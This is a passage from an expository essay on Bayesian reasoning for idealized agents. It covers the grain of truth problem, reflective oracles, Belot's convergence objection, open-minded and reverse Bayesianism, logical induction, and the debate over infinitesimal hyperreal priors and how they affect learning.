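Game theorists have studied a cleaner version of this problem since Kalai and Lehrer posed it in 1993. Several agents play a game repeatedly, each uncertain which strategies the others are using. Each has a prior over some class of strategies and plays the best response to its beliefs. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This can be true of every agent only if their best responses are in the class. The grain of truth problem is to find an interesting class that meets this condition.

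Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small class of strategies that works. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, if it has one, or until another player defects, and then defects for good. If a player is nearly sure that its opponent will start defecting in round 10, its best response is to start in round 9, and that strategy is in the class too.

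Larger classes tend to fail. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give each of them a positive weight. The class of all computable strategies is countable, but the mixture over it is uncomputable, and the best response to that mixture is generally uncomputable too. Simulating the opponent doesn't help, since player 1 would have to simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on.

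In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this with a device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, possibly itself, will produce a given output with a probability above p. If the true probability is above p, the oracle answers yes, and if it is below p, the oracle answers no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (For programs that might never finish, the oracle fills in the missing probability.)

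The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output A than B, and then outputs whichever is less likely according to the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle is allowed to toss a coin.

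A player with access to such an oracle can predict opponents who also use it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best policy for a Bayesian agent over this class of environments can be computed with the oracle. The class therefore includes worlds with other, equally powerful Bayesian agents, and AIXI's list leaves those worlds out.

Wyeth and colleagues report that the earlier work did not fully solve the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it, and supply the missing results. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the players come to behave unpredictably, even though nothing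 requires a Bayesian to randomize. Players who don't know the rules still converge if they use Thompson sampling. All of this is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations, but nobody can tell how close the current one is.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can decide to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. A universal prior favors this kind of reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

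Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, acknowledge this progress but still call the grain of truth problem open, because they want a general and natural class that contains its own learner. The disagreement is partly about what counts as natural. Wyeth and colleagues answer the question as they state it, but all their players must share the same oracle, which has in effect already chosen one of the consistent ways for them to predict one another. Real machines have limited computing time, so they would need a class of similarly limited learners that includes themselves, which the reflective-oracle results don't provide. Kosoy and Pathak instead work with hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

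### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot mainly objects to what Bayesian agents believe about their own prospects. Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. After each bit, it gives a probability that the whole sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats some finite pattern forever. The agent succeeds if this probability eventually stays on the correct side of 1/2. No finite amount of data can settle the question, because any finite string of bits could begin either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one.

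Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever data the agent has seen, some continuation would raise the hypothesis's probability to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. One example gives half the weight to fair coin tosses and divides the rest among a list of the periodic sequences, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before it.

An adversary can defeat any open-minded agent. It shows zeros until the agent thinks the sequence is probably periodic, then irregular bits until the agent thinks it probably isn't, then repeats everything shown so far, and so on. The agent changes its mind infinitely often.

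Belot proves that such failures are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding as many bits as they like to the sequence, the second can make the agent fail no matter how the first plays. Yet a standard convergence theorem implies that the agent initially assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it will fail. Belot regards this as a kind of arrogance that Bayesian theory requires.

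Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the argument against agents with a single prior but denies that it applies to agents that represent their beliefs with a set of probability distributions. Even if every distribution in the set eventually gets the answer right, there may be no time by which all of them have done so.

Adam Elga instead gives up countable additivity. De Finetti's lottery shows how this can make an agent modest. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, and 1/2 to a sequence of fair tosses that turns to all zeros after some stage, which the lottery picks. The probability that the tosses have stopped by any particular stage is zero, so any finite string is equally likely under both hypotheses. The agent therefore knows in advance that its probability for each hypothesis will always stay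 at 1/2.

Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart develop this reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the priors they and Elga propose are deceptive, not modest. An agent with such a prior may also accept the pair of bets on two lotteries that guarantees a loss.

In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger keeps a single prior and the usual axioms but adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. He proves that an agent can then give an ordinary positive probability to never converging on hypotheses that it expects to be beyond the reach of finite evidence. He also mentions critics who think Belot's topological notion of "typical" has no bearing on probability.

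Whether an infinite sequence is periodic rarely matters to an agent that has to act. In Belot's example, a prior that gives every finite string a positive probability still leads the agent towards the true sequence, one bit at a time. The more practical lesson is that an agent calculates its chance of learning the truth using the same prior that may be wrong. The coin agent in the doubling-block example would have been certain that its forecasts would converge.

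### Making room for new hypotheses

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should divide their probabilities between the hypotheses seriously proposed so far and a catch-all for all others. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn turned this into a formal method in 2016. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines several versions of it.

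In the simplest version, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x(E), and Bayes' rule for an ordinary hypothesis H becomes

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / (S + τ × x(E))

where S is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the formulated hypotheses. Nobody knows x(E), so the formula doesn't produce a number.

For the pump controller, suppose the catch-all gets a prior of 0.1 and the two original hypotheses share the remaining 0.9 in their old ratio. When the alarm goes off, the probability of the catch-all could be anywhere from 0, if unknown causes never set off alarms, to about 0.40, if they always do. The probability that the pump is failing could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47. The odds between a sound pump and a failing one are still 9 to 8, because the unknown term cancels out. But the controller needs more than those odds to choose an action, and it has no utility value to assign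 to running the pump under a hypothesis that nobody has described.

Another version avoids the unknown term by working only with probabilities conditional on the current list. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it a posterior p of its choice and multiplies the others' posteriors by 1 − p. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this can prevent learning even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. Suppose a coin produces ones 90% of the time and the agent's list already includes this hypothesis. If people keep proposing false hypotheses that each assign probability 1 to a zero on the next toss, and the agent gives each a posterior of 0.2, its forecast for zero will repeatedly rise to at least 0.2 when it should be 0.1.

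A new hypothesis can reach a high posterior even if its prior must come from a limited reserve and is then updated on the old evidence, because people can invent the hypothesis after seeing the data and tailor it to fit perfectly. After ten typical tosses, a hypothesis tailored to match every one needs a prior of only about 1/200 to reach a posterior above 1/10. After 100 tosses, a prior of 10^-15 is enough.

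Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore set the likelihood of a new hypothesis on past data equal to the probability that the agent itself had given those data, so old evidence counts neither for nor against the hypothesis. Combined with a limited reserve, this restores convergence to the true hypothesis once somebody has formulated it. The drawback is that a new hypothesis gains no support from explaining old puzzles. If the pump has run smoothly through a week of alarms and an engineer then thinks of a wiring fault, those alarms can't count in favour of her idea.

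Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that keeps the probability ratios among old hypotheses when a new one is added, comes from a 2013 paper by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can change how old evidence bears on old hypotheses. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him, which he hadn't considered. This new possibility should make an affair less probable relative to the two being just friends.

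The pump example shows how much depends on what the rule applies to. Suppose that after one alarm, the controller learns that the wiring might be faulty. It goes back to the start and gives a prior of 0.05 to "sound pump, faulty wiring", a hypothesis under which the alarm always sounds. It then recalculates:

| Hypothesis | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sound pump, working alarm | 0.53 | 0.40 |
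| Failing pump | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Sound pump, faulty wiring | not considered | 0.24 |

The probabilities of the first two hypotheses are in the ratio 9 to 8 in both columns, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But the probability that the pump is sound has risen from 0.53 to 0.64, so the ratio between "sound" and "failing" has changed. The rule works here for complete descriptions that each have a definite likelihood, but it fails for a broader claim that gains a new way of being true, as "friendship" does in Steele and Stefánsson's example.

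### Credences about unproved sentences

An agent can also be uncertain about the consequences of what it already knows. It may know the axioms of arithmetic and still not know whether a particular sentence follows from them. Ordinary probability theory requires the agent to assign probability 1 to every provable sentence from the start, which no real reasoner can do.

"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The traders are efficient computer programs that each follow their own trading rule, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

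This requirement keeps the limiting price of an undecided sentence above zero. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. If the limiting price were zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, and each might still pay a dollar because the axioms never refute the sentence. The requirement forbids this unlimited possible gain for a risk of one dollar. Similarly, a trader that bets against the sentence keeps the limiting price below 1 if the axioms never prove it.

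Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the requirement. Each day it takes a growing list of traders and finds prices at which their combined trades can earn at most a tiny amount. A trader doesn't need a complete theory of the world. One that detects a single pattern can correct the prices that the pattern affects and ignore the rest, so the reasoner can benefit from partial knowledge even when no trader has the full truth. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and we can't tell from the argument about the limit how long any particular price will take to become reliable.

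## Infinitesimal priors and the objections to them

An agent that uses real-valued probabilities cannot give infinitely many hypotheses the same positive probability, because any positive real number exceeds 1 when added to itself enough times. A positive infinitesimal is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, so no finite number of copies adds up to 1. An agent that uses infinitesimals can therefore give every possibility a positive probability, however many there are.

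In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Wenmackers traces the idea to the 1930s, when de Finetti noticed that a ranking of events by probability can make finer distinctions than real numbers allow, though he continued to use real numbers. The logician Abraham Robinson developed a consistent theory of infinitesimals in the 1960s, and in 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used it to assign the same infinitesimal probability to every point on a line that a dart might hit. Lewis and Skyrms brought the idea to a wider philosophical audience in 1980.

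### Why a possible event should get more than zero

Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a line segment. Real-valued probability gives 0 to the event that it lands exactly at the midpoint, and also to the impossible event that it lands both to the left and to the right of the midpoint. Lewis objected that "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens." Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, treats this as a failure of measurement, because an event that happens seems more probable than a contradiction, yet both get the lowest value on the scale.

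Lewis also wanted an agent to be able to conditionalize on anything it might learn. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, and the agent learns that the result was one of four particular infinite sequences. Each should now have probability 1/4. But each had prior probability 0, so the usual formula gives 0/0. If each had the same infinitesimal prior probability ε, the formula would give ε/(4ε), which is 1/4.

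Easwaran answers that Popper's conditional probabilities can give the same 1/4 without infinitesimals. An agent can also distinguish the midpoint from the contradiction by keeping a separate record of open possibilities. Infinitesimals have the advantage of including this difference in the probability that the agent multiplies by its utilities.

### Building the hyperreal numbers

The standard construction represents each hyperreal number by an infinite sequence of real numbers. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes 5, 5, 5, and so on. To add or multiply two hyperreals, you add or multiply their sequences term by term.

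The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … represents an infinitesimal. Every term is above 0, but all terms after the thousandth are below 0.001, and the sequence eventually stays below any other positive real number too. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … represents an infinite number. Multiplying the two sequences term by term gives 1, 1, 1, …, so each is the reciprocal of the other.

Multiplying the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … position by position gives zero everywhere, though neither sequence is zero everywhere. In ordinary algebra, the product of two nonzero numbers is never zero. The construction therefore fixes which sets of positions count as large, and treats two sequences as the same number if they agree on a large set. For every set of positions, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. No finite set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set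 that contains a large one.

Mathematicians call such a collection of large sets a nonprincipal ultrafilter, and the resulting number system an ultrapower. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 1 if the even positions form a large set and 0 if the odd positions do. Many ultrafilters exist, and these rules don't determine which one to use.

The hyperreals are useful because of the transfer principle. *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes* (Bottazzi and Katz, 2025) describes both the principle and the construction. Roughly, any statement about individual numbers that is true of the reals is also true of the hyperreals, so all the usual rules of arithmetic carry over. Statements about sets of numbers may not. For example, every set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but the set of infinitesimals has upper bounds and no least one. If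 a least upper bound b were infinitesimal, 2b would be a larger infinitesimal. If b were not infinitesimal, b/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

This matters because ordinary probability theory defines an infinite sum of probabilities as the least upper bound of its partial sums. Countable additivity therefore no longer makes sense in its usual form and has to be replaced.

### Axioms for probabilities that can be infinitesimal

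Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, supply a replacement. ("Non-Archimedean" describes number systems that contain infinitesimals.) Their axioms are, in outline:

- Every set of outcomes has a probability, which is a number in some extension of the reals.
- No probability is negative, and only the set of all outcomes has probability 1.
- The probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.
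- Given any finite, non-empty set of outcomes, all conditional probabilities are real numbers. A generalized limit of these conditional probabilities, taken over all the finite sets, gives the unconditional probability of each event.

Regularity follows because an event with probability 0 has a complement with probability 1. That complement contains every outcome, so the event is empty.

The last axiom replaces countable additivity and also restricts the priors an agent can have. Benci and colleagues prove that the ratio between the probabilities of any two single outcomes must be an ordinary real number. If each outcome is a hypothesis, the agent can't give one hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and another an infinitesimal prior, because the second would then have an infinitesimal probability given that one of the two is true. A designer who wants ordinary priors for a few hypotheses and infinitesimal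 priors for the rest must drop this axiom or divide each of those few into infinitely many finer outcomes.

### A fair lottery on the whole numbers

The axioms do allow a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The probability of a set of tickets is the hyperreal number represented by the sequence whose nth term is the fraction of the first n tickets that belong to the set. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, α.

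| Winning ticket | Fraction of the first n tickets | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Number 7 | 1/n, once n reaches 7 | 1/α |
| One of k named tickets | k/n, once n is large enough | k/α |
| A perfect square | about 1/√n | about 1/√α |
| An even number | 1/2 if n is even, 1/2 − 1/(2n) if n is odd | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) |
| Any number except 7 | 1 − 1/n, once n reaches 7 | 1 − 1/α |

Every ticket has the same positive probability, 1/α, which is infinitesimal because k/α stays below 1 for every ordinary whole number k. The probability that some perfect square wins is also infinitesimal, but it is infinitely many times the probability that number 7 wins. Rounding each probability to the nearest real number gives a lottery of de Finetti's kind, with probability 0 for each ticket and 1/2 for the even numbers.

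The probability of drawing an even-numbered ticket depends on the choice of ultrafilter. Five of the first ten tickets are even, but only five of the first eleven, so it matters whether the even or the odd values of n form a large set. Benci and colleagues point out that a modeller can choose the ultrafilter. If the fractions use only values of n that are factorials (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on), the multiples of any whole number k have probability exactly 1/k.

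However, no choice can make every set's probability exactly equal to its long-run frequency, because adding ticket 7 to a set that lacks it raises the probability but leaves the frequency unchanged. Fair lotteries on the real line have a similar limitation. If every point between 0 and √2 is equally likely, the probability of a point below 1 can be infinitely close to 1/√2 but never exactly 1/√2.

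### Williamson's infinite run of heads

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that some possible events must have probability zero even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Parker sets out the reasoning in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (2018). Someone tosses a fair coin once a second, forever. Let H1 be the event that every toss lands heads, and H2 the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.

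1. H1 happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and H2 happens.
2. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so P(H1) = ½ × P(H2).
3. H1 and H2 are exactly alike, except that H2 starts a second later, so P(H1) = P(H2).
4. Therefore P(H1) = ½ × P(H1), and the only number equal to half of itself is 0.

The last step uses only basic algebra, so it holds for hyperreals as well. An endless run of heads is possible, so regularity fails.

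A defender of regularity has to reject the third step. Colin Howson rejected it by comparing the sets that represent the two events. H1 contains only the infinite sequence of all heads, while H2 contains two sequences, because the first toss can land either way. If each sequence has probability ε, then H1 has probability ε and H2 has 2ε. A set with one member can't be structurally identical to a set with two, so Howson saw no reason to give the events equal probabilities.

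Parker replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, not sets. Each toss in H1 matches the next toss in H2, with the same coin and the same interval between tosses. The first toss is irrelevant to H2, just as lunch is irrelevant to winning the lottery, even though "I win the lottery today" can be split into "I win and have tuna for lunch" and "I win and don't have tuna for lunch".

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) object that Williamson mixes two models, one that starts counting at the first toss and another that starts at the second. H1 in the first model has the same probability as H2 in the second, but that doesn't make their probabilities equal within either model. Parker answers that Williamson never switches models. His premise is that physically identical events have equal probabilities in any accurate model, and a regular model that covers both events must violate it.

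Parker supports the premise by assuming that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that the laws together with local circumstances determine an event's chance. So starting the same experiment a second later can't change the chance of any result. Hofweber avoids the conclusion by denying that laws and local circumstances determine the chances. Parker thinks this gives up a lot to keep regularity.

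For an agent that bets, the original example partly favours regularity. A bet on H2 wins whenever a bet on H1 does, and also if the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads. The bet on H2 is therefore better at the same price, and an agent that gives H2 twice the infinitesimal probability of H1 ranks the two bets correctly.

Parker's earlier paper, *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, recounts Williamson's harder version of the problem, which adds a second, identical coin. This coin starts its own endless series of tosses at the moment of the first coin's second toss. The chance that it always lands heads should equal P(H1), because it is the same experiment started later, and also P(H2), because the two coins are tossed at the same times. A regular agent must reject at least one of these equalities, and it can't justify doing so by pointing out that one event includes the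 other.

### Circles, shifted sets and urns

Parker's circle example needs only one throw of a dart, so it avoids the objection that endless series of tosses are peculiar and that symmetry should hold only for experiments that end. We mark a point on a circle, then the point one radian around from it, and so on forever. A full turn is 2π radians, and 2π is irrational, so no point is marked twice. Rotating the set by one radian moves each mark to the place of the next, so the rotated set is the original without its starting point. If the dart is equally likely to hit the original set and the rotated one, the starting point must have probability zero.

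In this example the rotated set is part of the original, so a defender of regularity can say that it ought to be less probable. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* blocks that reply with a similar set on a line segment, where points shifted past one end re-enter at the other. It divides the set into pieces short enough that none overlaps its shifted copy. If every piece were as probable as its copy, the whole set would be as probable as its shifted copy, which regularity rules out. So at least one piece must differ in probability from its copy, even though neither is part of the other.

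Parker admits he doesn't know whether physical quantities have exact real values. But defenders of regularity introduced infinitesimals to deal with idealized darts and endless coin tosses, so they can't easily dismiss these examples as unrealistic.

In 2018, Benci and colleagues constructed another case to refute it. One ticket is removed from the infinite urn. Each remaining ticket's probability should rise from 1/α to 1/(α − 1), yet the urn looks the same. They again answer that the two values belong to different ways of labelling the tickets. Parker rejects that answer for the same reason as before. He also doubts the case itself, because removing a ticket is not the same as learning that it lost, so the probabilities of the others need not rise.

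He uses the urn to argue against a compromise on which regularity fails only where symmetry arguments rule it out. Suppose regularity fails for some lottery machine, and a second machine is identical except for a sensor that switches it to a different mechanism if a ticket is missing. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to the second machine, but the two work exactly alike when all the tickets are present. It would be odd if only the second machine's chances were regular.

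Bottazzi and Katz question how these examples are set up. An endless series numbered 1, 2, 3, … is only one mathematical model of a very large number of tosses. Another uses N tosses, where N is an infinite hyperreal whole number. The probability that they all land heads is then 2^-N. Without the first toss, there are N − 1 tosses, and the probability of all heads is twice as large. The two series have different lengths, so there is no reason to expect equal probabilities.

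They model a spinner the same way, with N equally spaced stopping points. Turning the dial by any multiple of 1/N of a circle leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and for suitable N this includes every rational fraction of a turn. In every model of this type, at least one real rotation changes some of the probabilities. However, some models give exactly equal probabilities to any two intervals of the same length, if each includes its left endpoint and excludes its right.

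This changes Williamson's example more than it answers it. If the series has one toss for every ordinary whole number, dropping the first toss still leaves a series just like the original, so regularity and complete symmetry can't both hold. Real-valued probability gives up regularity to keep the symmetry, while hyperreal probability stays regular but violates the symmetry by an infinitesimal amount. Parker's objection is strong if the aim is to describe physical chances, because the hyperreal probabilities still depend, if only infinitesimally, on the starting time.

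### Too many possibilities for any number system

A different objection is that any given hyperreal system has too few numbers if the set of possible outcomes is large enough. The philosopher Alexander Pruss proved this in 2013, and Hofweber summarizes the proof. The axiom of choice allows all the outcomes to be arranged in an order in which every non-empty set of them has a first member. For each outcome, there is a set of the outcomes that come before it. Each of these sets contains all the earlier ones and more, so regularity requires it to have a higher probability than they do. The agent therefore needs a different number for every outcome. If there are more outcomes than numbers, it can't have a regular prior over all sets of outcomes.

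Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, strengthen the result with a theorem that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1904. Any rule that assigns each subset of a collection one member of that collection will assign the same member to some subset and a proper part of it. So regularity fails even if there are exactly as many outcomes as numbers.

Hájek describes the debate as an arms race. Critics of regularity propose a set of outcomes too large for the real numbers, defenders respond by using hyperreals, critics propose an even larger set, and so on. He concludes that regularity is untenable in anything like the standard theory of probability.

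Hofweber replies that we don't need one number system for every problem. We first look at the events and then choose numbers that can measure them, as we already do when we count collections. The natural numbers measure every finite collection, so they are suitable for counting apples even though they can't measure the collection of all natural numbers. He cites proofs that every set of outcomes has some hyperreal system with a regular probability measure, and that this measure can be infinitely close to any given real-valued one.

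This seems a good reply, and Mancosu and Massas also make it more precise. Under a standard assumption about the sizes of infinite sets (the generalized continuum hypothesis), a suitable hyperreal system of a given size exists exactly when that size is larger than the number of outcomes. Hofweber's approach provides no single scale for comparing probabilities across every conceivable problem, but an agent that faces one problem doesn't need one.

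### Which infinitesimal?

Easwaran mainly objects that hyperreals have more structure than anyone's beliefs do. In the lottery, for example, an agent may regard all the tickets as equally likely, but it is hard to see what in its state of mind would make the probability that an even-numbered ticket wins 1/2 rather than 1/2 − 1/(2α).

The philosopher Vann McGee showed that rounding hyperreal probabilities, both conditional and unconditional, to the nearest real number gives a Popper function, and that every Popper function arises in this way. He concluded that hyperreal probabilities and Popper functions amount to the same thing. Easwaran replies that many different hyperreal assignments round to the same Popper function, and he cites Joseph Halpern's result that some of these assignments lead to different decisions.

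Bottazzi and Katz respond that infinitesimals don't require an extension of the real numbers. The axiomatic system that Edward Nelson published in the 1970s keeps the same number line but adds the word "standard" to the language. Some positive real numbers are then smaller than every positive standard number. This weakens the complaint about exotic numbers, but it doesn't help the agent choose which infinitesimal to give each ticket.

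Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, makes the complaint about arbitrariness more precise. He points out that mathematicians can specify a single hyperreal system, contrary to what Hájek and Easwaran had argued. But he proves that any regular measure with infinitesimal values has a rival with the same intuitive features and different infinitesimals.

One can construct a rival prior by splitting each probability into its nearest real number and an infinitesimal remainder, then doubling the remainder. Each ticket then has probability 2/α instead of 1/α. Drawing an even number still has probability 1/2 if it had exactly that before. Probabilities still add up over any finite number of exclusive events, and every possible event still has a positive probability. If payoffs are ordinary real numbers, the order of expected utilities also stays the same, because only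 their infinitesimal parts double.

Katz (2020), in *foundations, analysis, and probability*, summarizes two papers in which he and Bottazzi argue that Pruss's rival probability assignments are "external", meaning that the transfer principle doesn't apply to them. Suppose a fair lottery has N tickets, where N is an infinite hyperreal whole number. By the transfer principle, the tickets' probabilities must sum to 1, just as in a finite lottery, so each ticket must have probability 1/N. If each had 2/N, the total would be 2.

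This works once N is given, but it moves the arbitrariness from the probabilities to the choice of N. A lottery with N + 1 tickets represents "infinitely many tickets" equally well and gives each ticket a slightly smaller probability.

Bottazzi and Katz (2025) add that real-valued probability has the same non-uniqueness problem. Length is the standard measure for a fair spinner, but given the usual axioms of set theory, some very irregular sets have no length. The measure can be extended to some of these sets in many ways that keep it unchanged under every rotation, and the usual assumptions about a fair spinner don't pick one out. Bottazzi and Katz conclude that critics can't reject infinitesimal models just for being non-unique. That conclusion is fair, but limited, because the real-valued extensions all assign the same probability to every single point and every interval, while rival hyperreal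 models can differ on the probability of a single ticket.

### If a designer simply chooses

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its number system without having to discover a uniquely correct one. This answers the cardinality argument, because the designer knows the hypothesis class before choosing the numbers. Pruss's rescaled alternatives also matter little, because if two priors lead to the same choices at ordinary payoffs, the designer can install either.

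The choice of ultrafilter can matter more, but for an event whose fractions settle towards a limit, such as drawing an even number, it affects behaviour only when the options are otherwise exactly tied. For example, an agent might have to choose between a dollar if the winning ticket is even and a dollar if it is odd. It is indifferent if its probability for even is exactly 1/2, but picks odd if that probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α). Adding a cent to the prize for even makes it pick even in both cases. The asymmetry in Williamson's coin example is just as small, so if payoffs are finite, it too matters only in ties.

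For other events, the fractions never settle. Of the first 999 tickets, one in nine has a number that begins with 1, but of the first 1,999, more than half do. The fraction keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as n grows, so one ultrafilter can make the probability about 0.11 and another about 0.56. If two agents using these ultrafilters are offered either 40 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if the winning number begins with 1, the first takes the 40 cents and the second takes the bet. A designer who stipulates an ultrafilter therefore also sets some of the agent's ordinary probabilities.

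A program can't store a complete ultrafilter, which has to classify uncountably many sets of positions. But it can calculate with simpler numbers, such as ratios of polynomials in a symbol ε, where ε is positive and smaller than every positive fraction. Mancosu and Massas prove that a countable number system of this kind is enough to give a regular probability to every finite set of outcomes and to every set that leaves out only finitely many. That covers "ticket 7" and "any ticket except 7", but not "an even-numbered ticket". Katz objects that number systems without the transfer principle can express less than the hyperreals.

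A designer who can put the hypotheses in a list, even an infinite one, may not need infinitesimals, since real-valued priors that shrink along the list can give each hypothesis a positive probability. Infinitesimals would let the designer give every hypothesis the same prior instead of favouring those that come first.

But the order of the list still matters. If the tickets are in the order 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, …, with two even numbers before each odd one, every ticket still has probability 1/α, but the probability of an even number is infinitely close to 2/3. Similarly, if the even-numbered computer programs in a list predict rain and the odd-numbered ones predict sun, reordering the list this way would change the forecast probability of rain from about 50% to about 67%, even though no program had gained weight relative to another.

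## What an infinitesimal prior does to learning and choice

Suppose a designer gives a hypothesis an infinitesimal prior. Evidence can then change the hypothesis's probability, which it could not do if the prior were zero. If an observation is eight times as probable under the hypothesis as under its rival, the odds on the hypothesis become eight times as large, but they remain infinitesimal.

To see why, let the old odds be ε and the likelihood ratio be an ordinary positive number r, so that the new odds are rε. For these to reach 1/n, for some whole number n, ε would have to be at least 1/(rn), but ε is smaller than every ordinary positive number. Further observations only multiply the odds by more ordinary numbers, so the odds remain infinitesimal after any finite number of observations.

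### A hundred heads in a row

An agent has two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it is fair. Each head is twice as probable under the first as under the second, so each head doubles the odds that the coin always lands heads. The table shows these odds for three starting points.

| Heads in a row | Ordinary prior | Infinitesimal prior | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-30 | ε | 0 |
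| 50 | about 10^-15 | 2^50 × ε | 0 |
| 100 | about 1.3 | 2^100 × ε | 0 |
| 120 | about 1.3 million | 2^120 × ε | 0 |

The agent with the ordinary prior reaches even odds after about 100 heads and is nearly certain 20 tosses later. Every entry in the third column, for the agent with the infinitesimal prior, is infinitesimal and would still be after a billion heads. That agent's forecast for the next toss stays infinitely close to 1/2, so it loses about 1 bit per toss for as long as the run lasts, while the first agent loses about 100 bits in total.

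Lewis wanted regularity so that evidence could lead an agent to believe any possible proposition. An infinitesimal prior technically satisfies regularity because it is greater than zero, but in this example the evidence persuades the agent no more than it would persuade one with a prior of zero.

The agent can still learn which of two infinitesimal hypotheses is more probable. If their priors are ε and 3ε, the odds between them are 1 to 3, and evidence changes those odds in the normal way. These changes have no visible effect on the agent's forecasts as long as some hypothesis with an ordinary prior has not been ruled out.

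Giving every hypothesis on an infinite list the same prior, 1/α, doesn't avoid the problem. In the fair lottery, learning that the winning number is even raises each even ticket's probability from 1/α to about 2/α, which is still infinitesimal. If the agent learns that the number is below 1,000, each remaining ticket's probability rises to 1/999, but the agent had given that evidence an infinitesimal probability.

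### When every ordinary hypothesis fails

A hypothesis with an infinitesimal prior can become probable if the evidence rules out every hypothesis with a larger, non-infinitesimal prior. Suppose an agent divides all but an infinitesimal ε of its probability between "always heads" and "always tails", and gives ε to "heads and tails alternate, starting with heads". If the first toss lands heads and the second lands tails, only the alternating hypothesis fits, so its probability becomes ε/ε = 1.

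With a prior of zero, Bayes' rule would have given 0/0, which is undefined. *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* explains that this leaves an agent whose prior contains zeros with many permissible ways to update. An agent that gives every possible world a positive probability, even if some are infinitesimal, has only one permissible way to update, so its prior determines in advance how it will react to anything it can observe.

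But the takeover is easy to prevent by adding a fair coin to the list with a prior of 10^-30. The fair coin gives heads followed by tails a probability of 1/4, so the odds of "alternate" against it are 4 × 10^30 × ε, which is infinitesimal. The agent becomes almost certain that the coin is fair, and remains so even after a million perfectly alternating tosses.

Thermometers and cameras, like the pump controller, have finitely many possible readings. An agent with such sensors can meet the exception only if every hypothesis of ordinary weight gives some part of the record a zero or infinitesimal probability. A single hypothesis of ordinary weight prevents this if it allows for random sensor faults, so that every reading always has an ordinary positive probability. If a designer sensibly includes even a one-in-a-billion chance of a random reading, the infinitesimal hypotheses never matter for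 prediction.

An exact measurement could overcome an infinitesimal prior. Suppose one hypothesis is that a dart lands at random on a line, and another, with an infinitesimal prior, is that it always hits the midpoint. Under the first, an exact hit on the midpoint has an infinitesimal probability, so observing one could make the second hypothesis the more probable one, depending on the ratio between its prior and that probability. But a sensor that divides the line into 1,000 cells gives a likelihood ratio of only 1,000 per throw.

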